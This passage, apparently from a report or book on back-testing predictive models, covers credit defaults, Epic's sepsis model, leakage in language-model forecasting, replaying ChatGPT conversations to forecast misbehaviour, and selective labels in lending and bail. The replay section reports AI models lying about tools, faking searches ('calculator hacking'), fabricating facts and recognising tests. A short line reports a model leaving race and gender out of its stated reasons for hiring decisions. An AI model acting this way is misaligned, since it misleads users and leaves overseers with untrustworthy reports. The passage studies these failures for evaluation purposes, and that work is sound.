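The 65 defaults exceed the predicted 50 by about 2.2 standard deviations. If the model's predictions were accurate, 65 or more defaults would occur only about 2% of the time, so an auditor would probably conclude that the model understates risk.

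Now suppose that each borrower's financial strength depends partly on the economy and partly on private luck. In a standard credit model, both follow a bell curve, and a borrower defaults if her strength falls below a cutoff set to give a 5% risk. The correlation between two borrowers' strength is called the asset correlation. If it is 0.05, the chance that two particular borrowers both default rises from 0.25% to about 0.307%. This sounds trivial, but 1,000 loans contain almost half a million pairs. If q is the chance that both borrowers in a pair default, the variance is:

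np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)(q − p²) = 47.5 + 568 ≈ 615

The standard deviation is therefore about 25, and the excess of 15 defaults is only 0.6 standard deviations. Even if the model were accurate, 65 or more defaults would occur in about one year in four.

More loans from the same year would barely help. With 100,000 loans, the default rate would have a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points if the loans were independent, but still about 2.4 points with an asset correlation of 0.05, because the same economy affects all the borrowers. The auditor needs loans from more years, or from places whose economies do not move together.

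The asset correlation is an estimate, and a lender that chooses it after a bad year can excuse almost any result, so it is one of the choices the lender should make in advance. Comparisons between groups are less exposed to this problem, because a recession does not explain why a model understated the risk of group B but not of group A, unless the recession hit group B harder.

### The Epic sepsis model

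The best-known back-test of a deployed medical model concerns sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. More than half of American hospitals use patient-record software from Epic Systems, which also sold hospitals a model that calculated each patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model.

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. In 183 stays, the model flagged a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

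Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* for Healthcare IT News. The company called the researchers' set-up hypothetical, said that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and argued that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better. It also pointed out that the model would probably have caught 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The complaint about tuning is reasonable, but the threshold argument does not explain the low AUROC, which covers every threshold. A higher threshold would also have missed even more patients.

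Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures came from how sepsis was labeled. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Singh's explanation that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores generated after clinicians had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

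Later research supported the concern about timing. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports a study in which the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment. Its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers counted only predictions made before treatment. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it was partly detecting that a doctor already suspected an infection.

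The Epic sepsis model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies of the model and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Almost all the variation between the studies reflected real differences rather than chance. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

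### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new sepsis prediction model that hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on live scores from 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The old model continued to run silently in the background, so the two could be compared on the same patients. The new model had a higher AUROC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

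The improvement is real, but hospitals could not copy each other's alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. At those thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. This exclusion removed 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. More than 100 organisations were still using the old model in August 2025.

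The choice of label still matters. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new model silently on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, and judged the same scores against three standard definitions:

| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
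| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public-health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

It is less clear whether the new model also relies on doctors' suspicions. Wong and colleagues found only a small drop in AUROC when they counted only predictions from before the first antibiotic, culture or lactate order. Dutta and colleagues also conclude that their results held up. But under the Sepsis-3 definition, their AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only predictions from before the first lactate test. Doctors often order that test because they suspect sepsis, so the drop deserves more attention than Dutta and colleagues give it.

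### Averages that hide failures

The overall AUROC of 0.89 in Dutta and colleagues' study includes many easy comparisons. About 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for nearly three quarters of the sepsis cases. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants alerts for its wards.

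The unit of analysis can matter even more. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new model on 31,951 hospital stays without local retraining. They first took the highest score from each stay, counting only the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it. The AUROC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one. They then checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

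The per-stay method uses the time sepsis began, which nobody at the bedside knows, and ignores earlier false alarms in patients who later develop sepsis. The hourly method is closer to what a nurse experiences, but its result depends on the chosen time window. Dutta and colleagues also assessed individual predictions within eight hours and got 0.84 with a locally trained model, so the low figure may not apply everywhere.

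A single threshold can also work very differently across groups. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, among patients over 69, it flagged 67% of those with sepsis and 32% of those without. Among patients under 34, it flagged 35% of those with sepsis and fewer than 1% of those without.

The AUROC can miss this kind of difference because it compares people within the same group. If a model gave every woman a score 10 points too low, the AUROC for women would stay the same, but fewer women with sepsis would trigger an alert. A group audit therefore also needs calibration and error rates.

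### Small groups

The number of bad outcomes in a group usually limits a back-test more than the number of people. Tuttle and colleagues had 4,015 stays by Black patients, but only 77 involved sepsis. The model caught 59.7% of those cases, compared with 63.1% of the 775 among White patients. The 95% interval for this gap runs from about 15 points in White patients' favour to 8 points in Black patients' favour, so the similar results don't rule out a large difference. Measuring the model's sensitivity for Black patients to within five points would take roughly 370 cases, or 19,000 stays. The 77 cases came from eleven weeks of data, so collecting 370 would take about a year.

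When a group has very few cases, even the margin of error can mislead. Only one of 1,397 obstetric admissions in Dutta and colleagues' data met the surveillance definition of sepsis, and the AUROC was 0.04, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.05. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, also with one case, the AUROC was 0.80 (0.78 to 0.81). With a single case, the AUROC is the share of other patients who had a lower score. The intervals are narrow because the researchers calculated them by resampling their own data, which contained only one patient with sepsis under each definition. An auditor should report the number of cases next to every group result. When there are too few cases, the auditor should combine several periods or say that the result is inconclusive.

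### Slow outcomes

Auditors can check a trading model's predictions every day, but they may have to wait a year or more to learn whether a borrower defaults. If they include recent loans and count every borrower who has not yet defaulted as good, they will underestimate the default rate. Suppose a lender makes the same number of loans at the start of each month, and 1% of each month's borrowers default in every month that follows, for a total of 12% after a year. At the end of December, the loans from January have had twelve months to default and those from December only one, so the average default rate so far is 6.5%. A model that correctly predicted 12% would seem to have predicted nearly twice the true rate.

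The simplest solution is to test only loans that are at least a year old, but by then the lender may have replaced the model. An auditor can also compare loans of the same age, or use survival analysis, which counts each loan only for the months in which the lender has observed it. To get results sooner, the auditor can use an early sign of default, such as falling thirty days behind within three months, but should first use older loans to check that the sign predicts default equally well in each group. If people in one group often pay late but catch up, the early sign will make them look riskier than they are.

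## Back-testing language models

An auditor who cannot wait a year for outcomes might ask today's model to forecast events that are already over. This test is sound for a credit model if the auditor restores the inputs as they stood at the time. But the developer of a language model may have trained it on text that reports what happened, so a correct forecast may be recall even when the inputs are properly restored.

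### Recall that looks like forecasting

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o whether American economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%, and told it to ignore everything after 2010. The model was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before that date and 98.0% for quarters after it. For quarters after its actual training cutoff in October 2023, it was right 40% of the time. The last figure is rough because it covers fewer than ten quarters, but so large a fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

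Removing company names, numbers, places and dates from transcripts of calls with investors did not solve the problem either. GPT-4o still identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time, and it gave the right quarter and year for Apple's calls 93.2% of the time. Even if telling a model to ignore the future lowered its accuracy, an auditor could not tell whether the model was forecasting without using later information or imitating a worse forecaster.

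Models can also misremember when information became available. *Total Recall* (2025), a Federal Reserve study of economic statistics, found that models often recall release dates accurately. But across many data series, a model asked about a given day is likely to treat at least one figure as available before its release.

### How later information gets in

A back-test that uses only events after a model's training cutoff may still include events covered in its training data. Developers publish cutoff dates to tell users when answers may be out of date, and they don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-4o. Asked when President Biden met President Xi in 2023, the model answered that it had no record of a meeting. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November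 2023, a month later than the official date, it answered with the correct day, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since in October newspapers had already discussed a November visit.

A model's release date is a safer limit, as long as the developer has not since added news to the system prompt. But it leaves less to test, because developers replace models quickly. Few questions resolve while a model is still current, and those that do concern the near future.

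Search tools can also leak later information. A search engine can restrict results to pages published before a certain date, but sites update old pages without changing the date. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limiting the results to January–September 2024, and got a page dated January that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. The ranking of results can leak information too. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. Searching a saved archive with an older or simpler ranking method would fix this, although the results would probably be worse. Filtering out pages that mention later events would still leave the ranking of the remaining pages affected.

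The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Suppose that in 2021 someone asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. An auditor can use the question in 2025 because the answer is known. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if it was "no", and a model given the test date can deduce this. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be answered without forecasting for reasons like this. The auditor can avoid the problem by keeping only questions that would have been settled by the test date whatever the answer.

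Questions written from news reports after the events are worse for back-testing than questions written beforehand, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. A small 2021 language model trained on one such dataset, and given only each question and four possible answers, chose correctly up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Leaked information can include other people's forecasts as well as outcomes. Many test questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and a model that finds the market's odds can match human forecasters by copying those odds. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every model the odds and measuring how much it improves on them.

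### How much leakage inflates a score

Auditors often look for leakage by comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check can raise false alarms. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, and split the questions by date. Four of the models did significantly better on the older half, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the crowd's forecasts. The models could not have memorised the answers, and did better because their knowledge was less out of date for questions that resolved soon after their cutoffs.

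Zhang and Stadie prove that an auditor cannot distinguish this legitimate advantage from leakage using only forecasts and outcomes, however many questions the auditor uses. One option is to also check for a sudden drop in performance at the cutoff, which suggests leakage because useful background knowledge should fade gradually. Another is to compare the model with a similar one that has not seen the outcomes and whose knowledge ages in the same way.

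Even a faint memory of the outcome can distort the score. Suppose that, without leaked information, a model would give a 40% chance to an event that then happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a leak moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the score falls by three quarters, to 0.09. In general, a leak that moves the forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome reduces the Brier score by a fraction w(2 − w).

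To measure the effect of leakage directly, the researchers trained two copies of a Qwen model on text that included invented news stories about forecasting questions. The text was the same for both, except that only one copy's stories gave the outcomes. A single story per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, sixteen by about 0.04 and sixty-four by 0.063. For comparison, answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. With sixty-four stories, the improvement was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of questions and 0.010 on the easiest, so leakage helps most where a model would otherwise do badly.

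The evidence from commercial models is thinner. Zhang and Stadie found a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff, using archived forecasts by older OpenAI models for comparison, but only 60 questions fell on one side of the cutoff. When they used models from other companies instead, the jump was 0.034 and not significant. A separate test of five models found no significant leakage, but it could have missed inflation below a threshold that ranged from 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model.

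Other researchers look for leakage in individual forecasts. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers a statistical test of whether a forecast's apparent accuracy depends on memorisation. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits a model's explanation into separate claims and checks whether each was knowable at the time. This check can catch a model that cites a later event, but not one that was influenced by the event and didn't mention it. Claude 4 Sonnet similarly left race and gender out of its explanations of hiring decisions.

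### Forecasts made before the event

The most reliable remedy is to record the forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. The auditor saves each forecast with its date, the model version, the instructions and any search results, then fixes the scoring rule and waits for the outcomes.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs such a test with bots built on language models. In the latest round, covering May to August 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

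The latest gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the result is compatible with a lead of around six points for either side. The ten best bots are also atypical. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, and four of the professionals beat every individual bot.

ForecastBench, the source of Zhang and Stadie's questions, also collects forecasts before the outcomes are known. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

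Advance registration does not prevent a model from ranking high through a lucky gamble. If one election affects the answers to fifty questions, a model that treats one outcome as certain has a good chance of beating a model that gives probabilities that reflect the uncertainty. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing over several separate periods, so that no single event decides the ranking.

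### Replaying users' conversations

Most uses of a chatbot don't produce an outcome like a loan default or an election result. If a user asks for help with a tax form, no database records whether the answer was honest or harmful. But a developer can still predict how often a new model will misbehave and compare the prediction with the model's behavior after release.

OpenAI researchers described a way to do this in December 2025 and tested it on a larger scale in 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The method has four steps:

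1. Choose a user's message at random from recent conversations and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have another model check the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tools or helping with violent crime.
4. After release, run the same checks on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The method makes it harder for a model to recognise the test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for every group of conventional tests.

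Across three releases, the forecasts missed the observed rates by an average factor of 1.75. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something.

| Behaviour | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
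| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method predicted the jump in lying about tools very well, but underestimated the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21. Overall, it did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the previous model. It was more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, but a developer cannot know in advance which behaviours will change that much.

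To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the test software and the live product, not from changes in what users asked. Tools are especially hard to reproduce because a coding agent may edit files or call services that have since changed. In a separate experiment on OpenAI employees' coding sessions, another model simulated the tools' responses, with access to the original code and records. A model asked to tell the real session from the simulated one did no better than chance.

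The forecasts were only partly prospective. The researchers registered them before GPT-5.4's release in March 2026 but revised them in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the results. After seeing the results, they corrected two errors in the figures used for comparison, both of which had favoured their method.

To protect privacy, OpenAI removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data. The study left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attachments, so its rates may not hold for a company that uses the model to read contracts.

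Outside auditors generally cannot obtain such conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. They can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, but using it raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

Neither dataset is large enough to reveal rare failures reliably. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

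### When another model does the grading

In Williams and colleagues' study, GPT-5 Thinking graded the replayed and the real replies, whereas a back-test of loans takes its labels from borrowers' payments. If the grader makes the same mistakes on both sets of replies, the forecast can match the observed rate even though both rates are wrong.

A grader's mistakes matter most when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 10 in 100,000 replies are bad, and the grader catches 80% of them but also flags 0.02% of good replies. It will flag 8 bad replies and about 20 good ones, for a measured rate of 28 per 100,000. With 700,000 replies, the usual 95% interval would run from about 24 to 32. This is well above the true rate of 10 because the interval accounts only for sampling error, not for the grader's mistakes. If the true rate doubled to 20, the measured rate would rise only to 36.

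People can review the flagged replies to find the false alarms. Missed cases are much harder to count, because in this example a reviewer would have to read about 50,000 unflagged replies to find one. An auditor can instead mix in replies already known to be bad and see how many the grader catches, although planted examples may be easier to spot than real ones.

The grader's accuracy can also change from one model to the next. For behaviours such as deception, Williams and colleagues gave the grader the model's private reasoning, which often reveals what the model intended. If a new model's reasoning is harder to follow, the grader may miss more cases, and the new model will seem better behaved than it is. Updating the grader can also change the measured rates, so the auditor should regrade old replies with the updated grader before comparing models.

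Users' reactions offer a partial check. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. But this check also relied on AI judges to identify the violations, and users seemed to miss some of the problems the judges found.

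## Missing and misleading outcomes

A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, whereas an auditor can grade any reply a chatbot has written. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that, like loan repayment, appear only for people who received a certain decision. Bail has the same problem, because a court can see whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases that person. A back-test on the available outcomes therefore covers mainly people whom an earlier decision-maker thought were safe.

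### What 400 refusals can hide

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The lender approves 600 of them, and 30 of those borrowers default, a rate of 5%. The default rate among all 1,000 applicants would be 3% if the 400 refused applicants would all have repaid, and 43% if they would all have defaulted. The records are consistent with any rate in that range, and collecting more records of the same kind would not narrow it.

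Missing outcomes also make it harder to compare groups. In the first table of groups A and B, the lender approved 78% of group A's good borrowers and 60% of group B's, but those figures included refused applicants who would have repaid. A real lender would know only that 630 of its 700 borrowers from group A repaid, and 450 of its 500 from group B. The share of good borrowers it approved could be anywhere from 68% to 100% in group A and from 47% to 100% in group B. Without further information, an auditor could not tell which group's good borrowers were approved at a lower rate.

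### Approving a few at random

Suppose the lender picks 40 of the 400 refused applicants at random and approves them, and 8 default. Each refused applicant had a one-in-ten chance of being picked, so each one picked represents ten, and the 8 defaults represent 80. Adding the 30 defaults among the original borrowers gives an estimated 110 defaults per 1,000 applicants, or 11%.

This method is called inverse-probability weighting. The auditor divides each observed outcome by the chance that the lender would observe it:

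estimated default rate = (1/n) × Σ yᵢ / pᵢ

Here n is the number of applicants, and the sum covers everyone who got a loan. For each borrower, y is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment, and p is the chance of approval, which is 1 for the original 600 and 0.1 for the 40. The estimate is rough because there are so few random approvals, but its 95% interval, about 6% to 16%, is still much narrower than 3% to 43%.

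The method fails for anyone who had no chance of approval. Suppose the lender refused to consider 100 of the 400 because they had recently gone bankrupt, and drew its 40 from the other 300. Each of the 40 now stands for 7.5 people, and the estimate is 90 defaults among 900 applicants. The 100 bankrupt applicants could add between 0 and 100 defaults, so the overall rate is between 9% and 19%, before allowing for sampling error. A lender that always refuses applicants above a fixed risk threshold leaves all of them with no chance of approval. This helps explain why, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues, standard corrections for biased samples often fail here even when the records contain everything that influenced the decisions.

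The auditor also has to know each applicant's chance of approval. A lender that draws lots knows these chances, but an auditor of human decisions has to estimate them from the records. Suppose 100 applicants have identical records, and a loan officer approves 50 of them, of whom 2 default. Counting each borrower as two applicants gives an estimate of 4 defaults in 100. This could be too low if the officer also looked up court judgments for unpaid debts, which the lender's data don't include, and turned down everyone who had one. The 50 refused applicants could then be much riskier than the 50 borrowers.

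Statisticians call outcomes "missing at random" if the recorded facts account for which ones are missing, and "missing not at random" if something unrecorded also affected which ones are missing. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of court judgments and notes that lenders can seldom tell which situation they are in.

### Testing a new rule on old decisions

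The same weights can show how a different decision rule would have performed. Suppose a new model would approve 500 of the lender's original 600 borrowers, and 15 of those 500 defaulted. It would also approve 10 of the 40 people whom the lender picked at random, and 1 of those 10 defaulted. Each randomly picked person has a weight of ten, so these count as another 100 approvals and 10 defaults. In total, the new model would approve 600 people with 25 defaults, a rate of 4.2%, compared with 5% under the old rule.

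That comparison is fragile because a single borrower's outcome determines which rule looks better. If 2 of the 10 had defaulted, the estimate would have been 35 defaults, or 5.8%. To use this method, the lender must log each applicant's chance of approval at the time of the decision.

"Doubly robust" methods add a second model that predicts the missing outcomes, and they are right on average if either the weights or the predictions are correct. Kozodoi and colleagues see two obstacles to using them in credit. Lenders have no outcomes for refused applicants to learn from, and the methods work on one loan at a time, so they cannot produce the AUROC, which compares pairs of borrowers.

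Without any random approvals, the auditor could say only that the new model's default rate is between 2.5% and 19.2%. All of that uncertainty comes from the 100 people the new model would approve but the lender refused. If the new model approved only the other 500, its default rate would be 3%. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes having the same problem as a consultant to a small-loans company. The records could show whether an AI system was right to be stricter than the loan officers, but not whether it was right to be more generous.

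D'Amour's article describes a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that avoids this problem when a person makes the final decision. The lender randomly assigns applicants to officers who see the AI's advice or to officers who don't. Suppose each group of officers approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 borrowers default without the advice and 24 with it. Because assignment is random, both groups of applicants should contain about the same number of people who would default if they got a loan. The advised officers must therefore have refused about 6 more of these people, and approved about 6 more who would repay. The auditor can work this out without knowing how many potential defaulters there were.

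This reasoning assumes that the advice affects borrowers only through the decision whether to lend. If the advised officers also offered smaller loans, those loans might be easier to repay, and the comparison would overstate the officers' judgement. The method measures only the value of the advice to these officers. The data would still give only a range for the performance of an AI system that decided alone, although combining both sets of officers narrows it.

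### Lenient and strict judges

In New York City, which judge hears a bail case depends largely on who is working that day, and some judges release many more people than others. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used these differences in assignment and leniency to compare judges with a model that predicted whether defendants would fail to appear in court. The data covered 758,027 people arrested between 2008 and 2013.

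The most lenient fifth of the judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 76.3%. The researchers started with the people the lenient judges had released and simulated detaining those the model rated riskiest, until the release rate also fell to 76.3%. Because the lenient judges had released everyone who remained, the researchers knew how many of them had failed to appear. Using the model reduced failures to appear by 20.1% relative to the lenient judges, compared with 9.9% for the stricter judges. Lakkaraju and colleagues had proposed this procedure, called contraction, in the paper that introduced the term "selective labels".

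Contraction can mislead if lenient judges are better than stricter ones at spotting risks that are missing from the records. Suppose lenient judges detain every defendant with a gang tattoo, and stricter judges don't notice tattoos. The people the lenient judges release would then be safer than their records suggest, and the model would get credit for the judges' skill. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this by training a model on the people lenient judges released and using it to predict how those released by stricter judges would behave. The predictions were about right, which is evidence that the lenient judges had no such advantage.

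The procedure also cannot test a model that would release people whom even the lenient judges detained. To estimate what would happen if the model ranked all defendants, the researchers had to assume that detained people would have behaved like similar people who were released. On that assumption, using the model could cut failures to appear by 24.7% with no more people jailed, or cut the number jailed by 42% with no more failures. The researchers then assumed the worst case, in which everyone the most lenient judges had detained would have failed to appear. The model's advantage shrank to about 14% fewer failures or 19% fewer people in jail. This remaining advantage is better evidence than the first estimates, which depend on the assumption that detained people would have behaved like those released.

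Some other studies of leniency assume that a stricter judge would punish everyone a lenient judge would, plus a few more. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example in which this assumption is badly wrong. Three judges hear negligence cases against 600 people who were negligent and 400 who were careful. One finds 59% of them liable and another 51%. Their totals differ by only 80 people, but the first judge finds 240 more of the negligent people liable and 160 fewer of the careful ones.

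### Guessing how refused applicants would have behaved

Lenders have long tried to fill in the missing outcomes, a practice called reject inference. In the crudest version, a model trained on approved borrowers scores the refused applicants, and the analyst labels those above a chosen risk level as defaults. If an auditor then back-tests the same model on those labels, the test partly compares the model's predictions with labels derived from its own predictions.

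Another version, parcelling, assumes that refused applicants are more likely to default than borrowers with the same score. If 10% of borrowers in one score band default, the analyst might assume that refused applicants in that band are one and a half times as likely to default, and label 15% of them as defaults. The analyst chooses the multiplier by judgement. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) warns that when refusals depended on unrecorded facts, no one can test whether that judgement was appropriate.

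Kozodoi and colleagues could test reject inference because their data came from a lender that had approved some loans at random. They found that it improved credit models only modestly, and that testing it on ordinary approved borrowers, as most earlier studies did, gives misleading results.

In this study, correcting the back-test helped more than correcting the model. The method assigns each refused applicant a plausible outcome, drawn at random according to prior estimates of risk, then calculates the model's accuracy on all applicants, and repeats this many times. Using the results to decide how many applicants to accept raised profits by about 8%. The prior estimates could still be wrong, and checking them would again require approving some applicants at random.

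### What random approvals cost

Suppose the lender earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $6,000 on each default. Its 40 random approvals would earn $32,000 and lose $48,000, a net loss of $16,000, but the lender might discover that it has been turning away profitable customers. A presentation by IBM Research (2021) treats such approvals as an investment decision, in which the lender weighs the losses it takes while learning against its later gains.

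The lender can save money by giving people who only just missed approval a higher chance of being approved than the riskiest applicants. It might approve one in five of the first group and one in fifty of the second. But each default in the riskiest group would then count as fifty, so a single default would raise the estimated default rate among 1,000 applicants by five percentage points.

Random approvals can also harm borrowers. Of the 40 borrowers, 32 repaid a loan they would not otherwise have got. The other 8 ended up with a debt they couldn't pay and a worse credit record, and the lender had thought from the start that they were poor risks. The lender could limit the harm by making these loans smaller or writing off part of the debt. It should also mark the random approvals in its log. Otherwise, an auditor who finds that two people with the same record got different decisions may suspect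 discrimination, even though the lender chose between them at random.

Random releases are much harder to defend in bail cases, because a defendant whom a judge considers dangerous may hurt someone. This is why differences between judges are useful to researchers. Randomising who gets the AI's advice is also easier to justify than randomising the decision, because a judge still decides every case.

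### Missing outcomes that look like good ones

When a lender refuses a loan, the data contains no repayment outcome. When a judge denies bail, the data usually shows that the defendant appeared in court, because guards bring people in jail to their hearings. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) studied 90,732 cases from Pennsylvania. Only 0.01% of defendants who were denied bail failed to appear, typically because they had escaped or died.

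An auditor who counts detained defendants as not having absconded will penalise an accurate model. If a group of detained defendants would have had a 40% chance of absconding had they been released, and the model predicted 40%, the back-test would compare that prediction with almost no recorded failures. A model that assigned zero risk to everyone the judges had detained would look nearly perfect on those cases.

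Steging and Zbiegień trained three types of model using five ways of handling cases in which the person was detained. They kept the recorded outcome, counted every detention as a failure to appear, dropped the cases, dropped them and reweighted the rest, or copied outcomes from similar people who had been free. This choice sometimes affected the predictions more than the type of model did. None of the five assumptions can be verified, so an auditor should report how much the result changes between them.

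Data from police searches can mislead in a similar way. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) points out that police records show whether a person was carrying contraband only if officers searched that person. Treating everyone who wasn't searched as innocent would make the groups that police search least look the most law-abiding.

### Predicting cost instead of need

Even when every outcome is recorded, the label may measure the wrong thing. American hospitals and insurers use risk models to choose patients for programmes that provide extra nurses and appointments. By industry estimates, these models cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used models, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The programme was meant for people with complex health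 needs, but the model predicted each patient's care costs for the following year.

The model passed its back-test on cost. Black and White patients with the same score later cost roughly the same. At the median score, the averages were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

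Both results can hold because hospitals and insurers spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to get even for people with insurance, and that doctors' treatment of Black patients and those patients' lower trust in doctors may also contribute. A model that predicted cost more accurately would have reproduced this gap more closely.

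The researchers then used the hospital's data to train three new models that differed only in the label they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
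| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Using health instead of cost as the outcome nearly doubled the share of Black patients. An auditor who judged all three models by cost would still have picked the first.

The same paper is better known for a much larger estimate, that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. This estimate comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The simulation used the patients' actual health that year, which no model could have known in advance. People often mistake the estimate for the effect of changing the label, as Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) do in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*. The rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is a better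 guide to what a new label could achieve.

The model's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It measured 48,772 more chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. The maker and the researchers tried a label that combined health and cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

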